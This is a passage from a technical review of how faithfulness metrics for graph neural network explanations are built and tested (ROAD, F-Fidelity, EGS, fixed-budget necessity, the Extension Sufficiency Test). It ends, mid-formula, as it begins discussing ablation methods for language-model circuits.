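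The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80 percent with one explainer's masks, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

The same thing can happen with molecules. Suppose hydrogens are nodes and an experimenter deletes a nitro group's atoms and bonds from a benzene ring. The carbon that held the group now has two bonds, while the other ring carbons have three. If the explainer leaves non-mutagenic rings intact, a fine-tuned network can learn to associate the missing bond with mutagenicity. Training a network on the masks alone would show how serious this problem is for a given explainer and dataset.

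Rong and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAD ("remove and debias"). It fills in each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all their values together. This makes it much harder to tell which pixels are original, so less information about the mask leaks.

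To test ROAD, they ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the network, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. In the most-relevant-first test, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients moved from worst to best of four related methods. The images differed from those Hooker and colleagues used, but the change suggests that the leak caused part of SmoothGrad's poor result under ROAR.

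The new filling also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders, and skipping retraining cut the computing time to less than 1 percent of ROAR's. However, this agreement could come from a shared bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to the blurriness of attribution maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

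ROAD fills in removed pixels with weighted averages of their neighbors. This doesn't work for graphs, because a missing bond can't be estimated by averaging the bonds around it. The closest equivalent is to replace the removed part with a realistic fragment, but choosing that fragment has its own problems.

### F-Fidelity: one copy trained on random masks

F-Fidelity, or fine-tuned fidelity, avoids leaks in a simpler way. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a single copy of the network on randomly masked inputs, without consulting any explainer. The masks can't reveal the class because they don't depend on it, and every explainer faces the same copy. Applied to graphs, the copy minimizes

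$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(G \setminus R_\beta),\, y\big)\big]$$

where $R_\beta$ is a random set of at most a fraction β of the edges, $f$ is the copy, $y$ is the true label and $\ell$ is the usual training loss. The default β is 0.1.

The evaluation then works like robust fidelity, with random deletions from the explanation or the complement, but it never deletes more edges than the copy saw missing during fine-tuning. The cap lowers the removal rates where necessary:

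$$\alpha^{+} = \min\!\Big(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta|E|}{|S|}\Big) \qquad \alpha^{-} = \min\!\Big(\alpha^{-}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta|E|}{|E|-|S|}\Big)$$

For a molecule with 30 bonds, β = 0.1 caps the loss at three bonds per sample. If the original rates are 0.5, an explanation with 20 bonds would lose ten without the cap. The cap reduces α+ to 0.15, so the explanation loses three. This addresses a weakness of robust fidelity, which can remove so many edges from a large explanation that the graph is out of distribution again.

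The cap controls how many bonds are removed, but not which ones. Fine-tuning removes bonds at random from the whole molecule, while the evaluation removes them only from the explanation or only from the complement. If the explanation contains six of a molecule's 30 bonds, and the evaluation deletes three of those six, a random choice of three bonds would fall entirely within the explanation only about once in 200 times (20 of 4,060 combinations). The copy was therefore fine-tuned on few of the masks that matter most for Fidelity+, and it may still handle them poorly even if its average accuracy on random masks is high.

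F-Fidelity is much faster than ROAR when there are many explainers to compare. For two explainers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378. Fine-tuning accounted for 2,925 seconds of F-Fidelity's time and doesn't have to be repeated for each explainer. Each further explainer would therefore add about 550 seconds to F-Fidelity's total and about 3,700 to ROAR's. GInX-Eval, like ROAR, has to repeat its training for each explainer. One fine-tuning run of a GIN on MUTAG took 67 seconds, so ten removal levels with five repetitions take almost an hour per explainer.

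### Finding the size of the explanation

Because of the cap, F-Fidelity can sometimes also reveal how many inputs matter. Suppose three of a molecule's 30 bonds are important, the explainer ranks them first, β is 0.1 and the original α+ is 0.5. The experimenter scores explanations of increasing size:

- Up to three bonds, every added bond is important, so random deletion removes more important bonds and the score rises.
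- From three to six, deletion removes more bonds in total, but a smaller share of them are important. These effects cancel, and the score stays level.
- Beyond six, the cap holds the number of deleted bonds at three, while unimportant bonds make up more and more of the explanation. The score falls.

The curve is flat between the true size, three, and the point where the cap takes effect, $\beta|E|/\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}} = 6$. Changing β moves only the second point, so repeating the measurement with several values of β identifies the true size.

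Zheng and colleagues prove that the score rises before the plateau and falls after it. They assume that inputs fall into tiers of equal importance, that the explainer ranks them by exact Shapley values, and that, within the cap, the fine-tuned copy's chance of being correct equals the probability of the true class given the remaining inputs. They tested this on coloured images of digits, with the digit covering between 10 and 25 percent of the image. The curves changed direction at about the predicted points, though more gradually than in the theory. A molecule would be a harder case, since two bonds of a nitro group may matter only together and few explainers rank bonds perfectly.

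### Tests with deliberately worsened explanations

The noise test that robust fidelity failed with Grad-CAM was part of a comparison that also covered ROAR and F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues increased the noise from none to 100 percent in six steps, averaged each metric over explanation sizes from 5 to 95 percent of the image, and correlated the resulting ranking with the true one. For the Fidelity+ versions, the ideal correlation is −1.

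| Explainer and images | Fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse order, and only F-Fidelity's correlation with the correct order had the right sign. F-Fidelity was still far from perfect there, and it was weak with LayerCAM, a related explainer. The table omits the easier Fidelity− versions of these tests, in which all four metrics ranked the explanations perfectly.

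The shape of the masks is a likely reason for the reversal. Grad-CAM selects compact regions, and noise scatters the selection across the image. The classifier in these tests was very sensitive to scattered missing pixels, so plain Fidelity+ would give the noisier explanation a higher score because masking it disrupts the classifier more. Fine-tuning on scattered masks reduces this sensitivity. For ROAR, the position of a compact patch can also reveal the class, and noise would make that cue weaker.

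The test assumes that the original explanation is better than noise. This is plausible for Grad-CAM, but for time series and text Zheng and colleagues started from Integrated Gradients, one of the explainers that did no better than random under ROAR. The test also checks only whether a metric detects added noise, which is easier than ranking two sensible explainers that give different explanations.

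The most important limitation for GNNs is that the F-Fidelity paper doesn't test the metric on graphs, even in its appendix. Its experiments cover images, time series and text, and on text plain fidelity was already almost perfect in most cases. Random edge deletion changes node degrees, disconnects molecules and breaks valence rules, while blanking out a pixel has no comparable effects. The image results are a reason to try F-Fidelity on graphs, but they don't show that it works there.

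### Whether the fine-tuned copy represents the original

F-Fidelity still uses one network to score explanations of another, so Zheng and colleagues checked how similar the fine-tuned copy is to the original. For the standard image classifier on CIFAR-100, accuracy on intact images was 73.2 percent before fine-tuning and 73.1 percent after. With 10 percent of the pixels missing, the original's accuracy fell to 42 percent, while the copy still reached 73.0 percent.

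Other networks changed more. A vision transformer's accuracy on intact images fell from 50.3 to 46.9 percent. On a boiler fault-detection dataset, one network's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 86.4 percent, so the copy must have classified at least 4 percent of the intact examples differently. Zheng and colleagues also found that a higher β makes the copy more robust but lowers its agreement with the original's predictions. They recommend a moderate value such as 0.1.

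Two networks can make the same predictions while relying on different inputs. Frye and colleagues' two income-prediction networks almost always made the same prediction, although fine-tuning had made the second much less dependent on the sex input. Random masking could cause a similar change. If a network relies entirely on the nitro group, fine-tuning a copy on molecules with missing nitro bonds encourages it to use other evidence as a backup. Deleting the nitro group then affects the copy less than it would affect a version of the original that had only adapted to missing bonds.

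Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for the original network and the copy on a few images and found that they highlighted similar regions. This is encouraging, but a visual comparison can't detect small changes in what a network uses. A stronger check would be to run the same explainer on both networks for every test graph and measure how much the selected edges overlap. Experimenters could also report robust fidelity on the original next to F-Fidelity on the copy. If the two metrics rank explainers differently, the cause could be the original's fragility or a real difference between the networks.

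F-Fidelity also uses the true label as its reference class. When the original network is wrong, its explanation should account for the mistake, but the score is based on a class the network didn't predict. Using the original network's prediction instead would be easy and would test faithfulness better.

### Scoring explanations by how well they help a network generalize

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which tests whether an explanation helps a new network classify graphs that differ from its training data. The score does not require deleting any part of a graph. They reason that the true cause of a property stays the same when other things change, so a network that concentrates on the nitro group should also work on heavier molecules, while one that relies on accidental patterns should not.

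The new network trains on whole graphs, with a penalty for paying attention to the wrong nodes:

$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c + \lambda \sum_v \Big(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log p_c\Big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. In the second, $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for nodes inside it, $\nabla_v$ measures how strongly the output responds to node $v$, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The score is the percentage gain in accuracy on the shifted test graphs over a network trained without the penalty:

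$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{plain}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{plain}}} \times 100\%$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, EGS is 5 percent. An explanation consisting of the whole graph would get a perfect Fidelity−, but its EGS is 0 because no node lies outside it and the penalty disappears.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two artificial datasets, TRIANGLE and PENTAGON, and two molecular ones. They divided each dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one group and tested on the others. They also removed molecules whose label didn't match the known motifs, so the motif determines the class more reliably than in the raw data.

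Guidance from the known motif gave a positive EGS in all 32 of the main results, which used a GAT, with gains from 0.01 to 10.58 percent. Each result is the largest gain among the three test groups, so if guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, seven in eight results, or about 28 of the 32, would still be positive. The size of the larger gains is therefore better evidence that guidance helps than the fact that all 32 are positive. With a GIN on one molecular dataset, two results were negative, which means that guidance made accuracy worse on all three test groups.

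The eight explainers scored below the known motif. On MUTAG most of them had positive scores, but Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, had negative scores for two of the four training groups. On TRIANGLE many explainers scored exactly zero because of how EGS uses their output, which has little to do with their quality. EGS finds the connected pattern that an explainer selects most often and marks every occurrence of it in every graph, instead of using the explainer's output for each graph directly. On TRIANGLE this pattern was often three nodes in a row, which occurs almost everywhere. Every node then counted as important, so the guided network trained exactly like the plain one.

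Even with a better way of extracting patterns, EGS would measure something different from fidelity. Suppose a network classifies molecules by their size, and an explainer correctly reveals this. Guiding a new network towards the same evidence would probably make it perform worse on heavier molecules, so the explanation would get a low EGS because it was faithful to a bad network.

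## Errors that remain when the distribution problem is reduced

Making the altered graphs more realistic doesn't fix every fault in a fidelity score. Suppose a benzene ring carries two nitro groups, and either one is enough for a network to predict "mutagenic". In this invented example, the probability of that class is 0.92 with both groups, 0.90 with one and 0.30 with neither. An explainer names one of the groups. If the graph leaves out hydrogens and the experimenter discards the loose atoms, deleting that group leaves nitrobenzene, an ordinary compound. The score is still close to zero:

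$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = 0.92 - 0.90 = 0.02$$

A methyl group that the network doesn't use would score about the same. The low score is correct in the sense that the prediction doesn't depend on this one nitro group, but it doesn't distinguish a group that has a backup from one that the network never uses. Partial removal, replacement and fine-tuning don't help, because they all leave the second nitro group in place.

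Fidelity− can distinguish a nitro group from a methyl group if the network handles small fragments well, since one nitro group supports the prediction and a methyl group doesn't. Shapley values can also distinguish them. Whichever nitro group is added first raises the probability by 0.60 and the other adds 0.02, so each has a Shapley value of 0.31, while the methyl group has a value of zero.

Explanations can also be redundant, meaning they contain more than the prediction needs. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) studies why networks that output their own explanations produce different ones when retrained with different random seeds. It traces the inconsistency to training that only weakly enforces short explanations. Redundancy was difficult to eliminate, but a simple ensemble reduced its harm.

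### A common template

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that most faithfulness metrics differ in only two choices: which altered graphs to try, and how to measure the change in the output. Let $P(G)$ be the network's class probabilities for $G$, and $d$ a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Let $q_S$ be a distribution over altered graphs that keep the explanation, and $q_{G\setminus S}$ one over altered graphs that keep the complement. Then:

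$$\text{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim q_S}\big[d(P(G), P(G'))\big] \qquad \text{Nec}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim q_{G\setminus S}}\big[d(P(G), P(G'))\big]$$

A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, and a necessary one has a high Nec. The familiar metrics follow from particular choices:

| Metric | Part kept | Change to the rest | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | S | Set features to zero | KL divergence |
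| Fidelity− | S | Delete all of it | Change in the predicted class's probability |
| Robust Fidelity− | S | Delete random edges | Same |
| Fidelity+ | Complement | Delete all of it | Same |
| Robust Fidelity+ | Complement | Delete random edges | Same |

The template uses the absolute change in probability, so a rise counts as much as a fall, unlike in the signed formulas.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that two metrics from this template can disagree completely about the same explanation. Suppose an explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score on one set of altered graphs. If some other graph contains the same explanation but gets a very different prediction, a second metric that tests only that graph will give the explanation the worst possible score. The second metric is chosen to produce a disagreement, so the proof doesn't show how often metrics disagree in practice. However, the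 standard metrics do test almost entirely different graphs. For example, Fidelity− tests one heavily reduced graph, while robust Fidelity− usually tests graphs with a few edges missing.

The fidelity score also depends on the distance used to compare the network's outputs. If the probabilities for three classes change from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4), the first class's probability hasn't changed, but the KL divergence is infinite.

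### The Motif2 rankings

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tested whether the choice of altered graphs affects real comparisons by scoring three networks on Motif2, a set of 24,000 artificial graphs. Each graph consists of a base, such as a ladder or a tree, and one of three motifs, which determines its class. The networks, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, each have a detector that selects a subgraph and a classifier that predicts the class from it. The selected subgraph serves as the explanation.

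One version of the sufficiency metric only deletes random edges from the complement. The other also uses complement swapping, which replaces the complement with that of another graph and joins the two parts with random edges. The researchers applied both versions to graphs with familiar bases and graphs with bases absent from training. They rescaled the scores so that 100 means the output never changed.

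| Bases | Network | Swapping and deletion | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | LECI | 81 | 82 |
| Familiar | GSAT | 78 | 84 |
| Familiar | CIGA | 65 | 73 |
| New | LECI | 83 | 88 |
| New | GSAT | 76 | 79 |
| New | CIGA | 85 | 86 |

Removing swapping changes the leading network from LECI to GSAT on familiar bases, and from CIGA to LECI on new bases. These reversals rest on differences of only 2 or 3 points, while scores varied by up to 9 points between training runs, so the table doesn't establish which network is ahead. On two other datasets, removing swapping never changed the order of the networks.

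CIGA's move from last place on familiar bases to first on new ones is much larger, but the graphs being explained also changed, so the metric may not be the cause. CIGA classified only 46 percent of Motif2 graphs with new bases correctly, and a network that gives similar outputs for many graphs gets a high sufficiency score no matter what it selects.

The result of complement swapping also depends on how good the donor graph's explanation is, because the swap takes everything outside that explanation. If the detector missed a nitro group in the donor molecule, the swap carries the group into the new molecule and can change the prediction, even if the explanation being tested is sound.

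### Irrelevant edges that cost nothing

Fidelity+ and robust Fidelity+ also fail to penalize an explanation for including edges that have no effect. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues illustrate this with a line of nodes that pass messages towards the first:

$$u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow u_3 \leftarrow \dots \leftarrow u_n$$

When a one-layer network classifies $u_1$, the end node of a line graph, only the edge from $u_2$ can affect the result. One explainer returns just that edge, and another returns the whole line. Computing Fidelity+ involves deleting the explanation, which removes $u_1$'s only source of messages in both cases, so the two explanations get the same score however long the line is.

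Random deletion doesn't help, because it treats each edge independently. If an explanation contains $r$ relevant edges, the probability that a sample loses at least one of them is:

$$1 - (1-\alpha^{+})^{r}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of irrelevant edges. At α+ = 0.1, a two-edge nitro group loses at least one edge in 19 percent of samples, even if the explanation also includes 18 irrelevant edges.

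The result is exact only for edges that have no effect. Such edges are easy to find in node classification but rare when a network pools a whole molecule. Extra edges with small effects can even raise the score. Comparing explanations of equal size reduces the problem, because every useless edge then takes the place of one that might matter. The flaw is most serious when the size of an explanation is left to the explainer.

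### A fixed deletion budget

The remedy that Azzolin, Longa and colleagues propose is to delete the same number of edges, $b$, from every explanation. If $|S|$ is the size of the explanation, the probability of deleting at least one relevant edge becomes:

$$1 - \binom{|S|-r}{b}\bigg/\binom{|S|}{b}$$

With a budget of one edge, this is $r/|S|$. It equals 1 for the two-edge nitro group, and adding 18 useless bonds lowers it to 0.1.

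The budget mustn't depend on the size of the explanation, since a larger explanation would then lose more edges and the penalty would disappear. It also shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph. Consider an explanation with two edges, one of them relevant, and a budget of 10 percent of the graph's edges. In a graph of 10 edges, the experimenter deletes one edge of the explanation, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph of 20 edges, the experimenter deletes both, so the relevant edge is always lost. The score therefore changes with the size of the graph even though the explanation is the same. To avoid this, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues set the budget as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

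By the same argument, F-Fidelity solves only part of the problem. Useless edges lower its score once the cap takes effect, but the cap is a fraction of each graph's edges, so scores on small and large graphs are hard to compare.

To test the fixed budget, the researchers took GSAT's edge rankings on Motif2 and treated either the top 30 percent or the top 90 percent of edges as the explanation. Higher scores are better:

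| Metric | Top 30 percent | Top 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fidelity+ | 18 | 21 |
| Necessity with a fixed budget | 54 | 34 |

Robust Fidelity+ slightly favoured the explanation that covered nearly the whole graph, while the new metric clearly favoured the shorter one. The budget here was 30 percent of the average graph, so in a typical graph the test deleted the entire shorter explanation. This is close to plain Fidelity+ and has the same distribution problem. But the same pattern appeared with budgets of 3 and 5 percent, and for LECI on a set of real molecules, so heavy deletion isn't the only reason.

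A fixed budget has its own bias. With a budget of one edge, the score is the average effect of deleting a single edge, so an explainer can maximize it by selecting only the most influential edge. The researchers guard against this by combining necessity with sufficiency in a harmonic mean. The budget doesn't solve the problem of backups either. If an explanation correctly includes both nitro groups, deleting any one edge still leaves a complete group, so the score is close to zero. An explanation no larger than the budget is deleted entirely, so the score still doesn't penalize useless edges in it.

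### When perfect faithfulness is useless

One possible response to disagreement between metrics is to require an explanation to satisfy all of them. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues define this ideal as strict faithfulness. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to its complement changes the output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output, and strictly faithful if it is both.

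This ideal is useless for an injective network, which never gives two different graphs the same output. If an explanation leaves out even one bond of a molecule, deleting that bond changes the output, however slightly, so the explanation isn't strictly sufficient. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the whole molecule. When the network classifies a single node, it is the node's whole neighbourhood, out to as many steps as the network has layers.

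This argument does not depend on the trained weights, so a network that detects nitro groups and one that counts atoms would have the same strictly faithful explanation. The result matters because a GNN must be injective to distinguish as many graphs as message passing allows, and GIN uses sums for this purpose. A network that preserves more information about its input therefore has less informative strictly faithful explanations.

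The proof assumes that the allowed changes only remove parts of the graph. If an experimenter can also add nodes and edges, a strictly faithful explanation may not exist, because adding another class's motif can change almost any prediction. The proof also counts even the smallest change in probability. A metric that considers only the predicted class ignores probability changes that leave the class the same, so shorter explanations can be perfectly faithful. In practice, researchers can look for explanations that are small enough and faithful enough, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues acknowledge, but they have to decide how much change in the prediction to tolerate and how large an explanation to accept.

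This result need not apply to networks with a separate detector and classifier. If the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, and the detector still selects that subgraph when the rest of the graph changes, a short explanation can be strictly faithful. In existing designs, however, information from the rest of the graph leaks through. The detector may give unimportant edges low weights instead of zero, or the readout may pool every node. Weighting each node in the readout by its importance raised the combined faithfulness score in 10 of 15 tests. Forcing the weights to be exactly 0 or 1 was riskier and reduced GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92 to 53 percent.

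### Explanations that only pass on the answer

A detector can also defeat the purpose of the design without such a leak. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that a self-explaining network can be perfectly accurate while all its explanations are irrelevant to the task.

In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, joined at random, plus one green and one violet node without any edges. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red, and to class 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they carry no information about the class. Now suppose the network works like this:

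1. The detector compares the numbers of red and blue nodes.
2. It selects the violet node if blue is in the majority, and the green node if not.
3. The classifier sees only the selected node. It outputs class 1 for violet and class 0 for green, and is undecided if it receives anything else.

The network classifies every graph correctly. For a graph with seven red and five blue nodes, its explanation is the green node, which doesn't show the counting that produced the answer. The detector has already computed the answer and uses the green node as a code to pass it to the classifier. The code is also arbitrary, since a second network could swap the two colours used in the code and be just as accurate, with the opposite explanation for every graph.

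Azzolin, Teso and colleagues proved that solutions of this kind achieve the lowest possible expected loss for five published designs, including GSAT, if every graph contains suitable nodes and the detector makes clear-cut selections. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favor other solutions over them, although the proof doesn't show how often training finds them.

The usual metrics struggle with this network. To score its explanation for the graph with seven red and five blue nodes, the experimenter alters the graph and runs both the detector and the classifier again:

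| Test | Altered graph | New output | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | Only the green node | Class 0, since blue has no majority | Sufficient |
| Robust Fidelity− | Some edges missing | Class 0, since the counts are the same | Sufficient |
| Fidelity+ | Green node missing | Undecided | Necessary |

All three results make the green node look like a good explanation. Fidelity+ is misleading because the classifier needs the green node only to receive the detector's output. Fidelity− would reveal the fault in a graph with a blue majority, because keeping only the violet node removes that majority.

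### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Removing three red nodes and nothing else would expose the network. Blue would then have a majority of five to four, and the prediction would change to class 1 although the green node is still there. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues built a metric that looks for such cases, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It takes the largest change in output over all graphs that contain the explanation and lie within the original graph:

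$$\text{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(P(G), P(G')\big)$$

Lower values are better. Fidelity− tests only the explanation by itself, and robust Fidelity− varies only the edges, while EST allows any combination of missing nodes and edges. EST also takes the maximum instead of the average, so one counterexample is enough to show that an explanation isn't sufficient.

Testing every such graph is impractical for a molecule of ordinary size. With 27 bonds outside the explanation, there are about 134 million ways to delete bonds alone. The researchers therefore tested a sample of 50 altered graphs per explanation. Adding graphs to the sample can raise the maximum but not lower it, so EST scores are comparable only if the sample sizes match.

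### A benchmark of known-unfaithful explanations

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues tested which metrics detect bad explanations by planting explanations in self-explaining networks. These consist of nodes that don't predict the class, such as punctuation marks in sentences, yet the networks remain accurate. GSAT classified 79.6 percent of MUTAG molecules correctly with planted explanations and 80.6 percent after normal training. Since the planted nodes can't account for this accuracy, the explanations must be unfaithful.

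The benchmark counts how many of these explanations each metric rejects. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if any of its altered graphs changes the predicted class. A necessity metric rejects one if any altered graph leaves the class unchanged. These are the percentages for GSAT:

| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | Complement swapping | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
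| Coloured nodes | 15 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| Digits | 38 | 65 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 5 | 21 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| Sentences | 19 | 51 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

On MUTAG, Fidelity+ accepted 95 percent of explanations that were certainly wrong. EST was the most consistent metric across the four datasets, though complement swapping did slightly better on MUTAG.

Swapping failed almost completely on the coloured nodes and the sentences, probably because it leaves out the donor graph's explanation. A donor can change a "green" prediction only if it has a blue majority, but the violet node is then the donor's explanation, so swapping leaves that node out. The new graph has a blue majority but no violet node to signal it. Each sentence graph has exactly one comma and one full stop, which would cause the same problem.

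The percentages exaggerate some of the differences between metrics. Basic Fidelity− tests one altered graph per explanation, while EST has 50 chances to find a change. The rejection rule is also stricter than normal practice, since robust fidelity usually averages over its samples. EST still accepted about half the planted explanations for the coloured nodes, although taking the maximum over all subgraphs would reject them. With larger samples, its rejection rate for these explanations rose to about 65 percent.

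A metric that rejects everything would also score perfectly on a benchmark made up entirely of bad explanations. In a separate test, though, EST correctly accepted explanations that contained all the relevant information, while complement swapping wrongly rejected them. But EST does not try to keep its altered graphs realistic, and because it takes the maximum, a single erratic output on a strange fragment is enough to make it reject a faithful explanation. On MUTAG, some of the 94 percent may reflect how the network responds to broken molecules rather than the fault in the explanations.

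Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this risk of false alarms because they have in mind an auditor who receives explanations from someone else and can't tell whether an altered graph is out of distribution. A false alarm harms that auditor less than a deceptive explanation that passes the test. A researcher comparing two honest explainers has less reason to accept so many false alarms. Restricting the test to realistic graphs would reduce them, but it would also leave fewer chances to catch a network whose explanations conceal what it uses.

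### Failures without planting

Self-explaining networks can also arrive at such explanations by themselves. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained the same designs normally, with settings that favoured short explanations, and found several cases:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes |
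| SMGNN, digits | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background pixels |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 80.6 | 64.5 | Single atoms that say little about the class |
| DIR, sentences | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and common words |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |
| GSAT, sentences | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |

Fidelity− was less reliable on these networks. For SMGNN on the coloured nodes, it rejected 54 percent of explanations on average, but with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across training runs.

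These failures arose without any intent to deceive, but the limits on explanation size were sometimes extreme. The researchers reduced the share of nodes that DIR may select from 60 to 10 percent for the sentences and from 50 to 1 percent for the coloured nodes. An explanation with almost no nodes can hardly be faithful when the network's task depends on whether most nodes are blue. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when a size limit doesn't suit the task than of how common the problem is under default settings.

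An explanation that contains the whole sentence, as in the last row of the table, always passes EST because it leaves nothing to alter. More generally, EST finds explanations that omit something important, but not those that include too much. The fixed-budget necessity score has the opposite strength, which is a reason to report both. For the molecule with two nitro groups, EST would accept an explanation that names either group, as long as the network handles the altered molecules sensibly, but it wouldn't reveal that the other group is a backup.

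### How researchers test the metrics

Before this benchmark, researchers had mostly tested faithfulness metrics against known motifs or against explanations that they had deliberately made worse. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranks explainers by a score that combines necessity and sufficiency, and compares this ranking with one based on agreement with the known motif. The two rankings were strongly correlated on three datasets, including a version of MUTAG. The paper concludes that the scores can also be trusted on datasets without a known motif. The reference explanations Truth, Random and Inverse, which Amara and colleagues used, also depend on the motif.

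Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned that judging explainers by a known motif can be unfair. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes the pitfalls they identified:

- A network may predict one class by default and look for evidence only of the other, as a network that detects only houses would on BA-2Motifs.
- Part of the motif may be enough for the prediction, in which case an explainer shouldn't lose marks for leaving out the rest.
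- A trivial method may find the motif without consulting the network, for example by selecting the nodes nearest to the one being classified.
- The network may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process other parts of the graph. An explainer that reports this correctly will disagree with the motif.

Redundancy causes the same problem here as it does for Fidelity+. If the reference contains one nitro group and the explainer selects the other, the explainer gets no credit for an equally good answer. *GNNInterpreter* points out that comparing an explanation with only one of several valid references can make the explanation look worse than it is.

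Better datasets remove some of these problems. Faber and colleagues built three artificial benchmarks to avoid them, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* provides ShapeGGen, a generator in which the number of motifs near a node determines its class. These datasets can rule out trivial answers and ambiguous labels, but they can't guarantee that a particular network has learned the intended rule. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* instead proposes choosing a separate reference for each network and class by searching for the most compact motif that still leads to the right prediction. This reference fits the network better, but if the search relies on the network's output for isolated motifs, it is subject to the same distribution problem it is supposed to help measure.

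Some tests make an explanation progressively worse, as with the corrupted motifs used for robust fidelity and the noisy image explanations used for F-Fidelity. For these tests, the researcher needs to know less, only that each version is worse than the one before. But the results can be misleading if the starting explanation is already unfaithful, or if the metric's score also depends on the size or shape of the versions.

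Researchers can test a metric on explanations known to be unfaithful without knowing the correct explanation. These tests can also show whether the metric rejects explanations that look right but are unfaithful, which agreement with a motif can't show. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues produced networks whose explanations closely matched what people expect but left out attributes that the networks also relied on. Such explanations agree very well with the motif, so a metric that correctly rejected them would appear to be wrong if judged by that agreement.

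This kind of test covers only explanations that omit what the network uses. It doesn't check whether a metric can rank two reasonable explanations. The coloured graphs could support a broader test, because their rule is simple enough that one can construct a network certain to follow it. An explanation containing all the red and blue nodes should then pass, one containing only the green node should fail, and one containing all three colours should score lower than the first because of the extra green node.

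## The same problem in ablation studies of language models

Researchers also explain a language model's output by picking out part of a graph, but the graph represents the model rather than its input. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running state for each one. In each layer, attention heads copy information between the tokens' states, and then a small network called an MLP processes each state separately. The heads and MLPs are the nodes of a computational graph, and edges connect each of them to the later parts that use its output. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour.

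To test a circuit, researchers give the model an ordinary sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing the outputs of those parts with other values. The circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before. This test resembles Fidelity−, with attention heads in place of bonds, and it raises the same doubt. The replacement values can produce internal states that never occurred in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

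### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Let $a(x)$ be the output of one part of the model on input $x$, and let $\tilde a$ be the value that replaces it. The four main types of ablation differ only in $\tilde a$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Zero:}\quad & \tilde a = 0 \\
\text{Mean:}\quad & \tilde a = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[a(x')\big] \\
\text{Resample:}\quad & \tilde a = a(x') \ \text{ for a randomly chosen input } x' \\
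\text{Optimal:}\quad & \tilde a = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(M(x; v),\, M(x)\big)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

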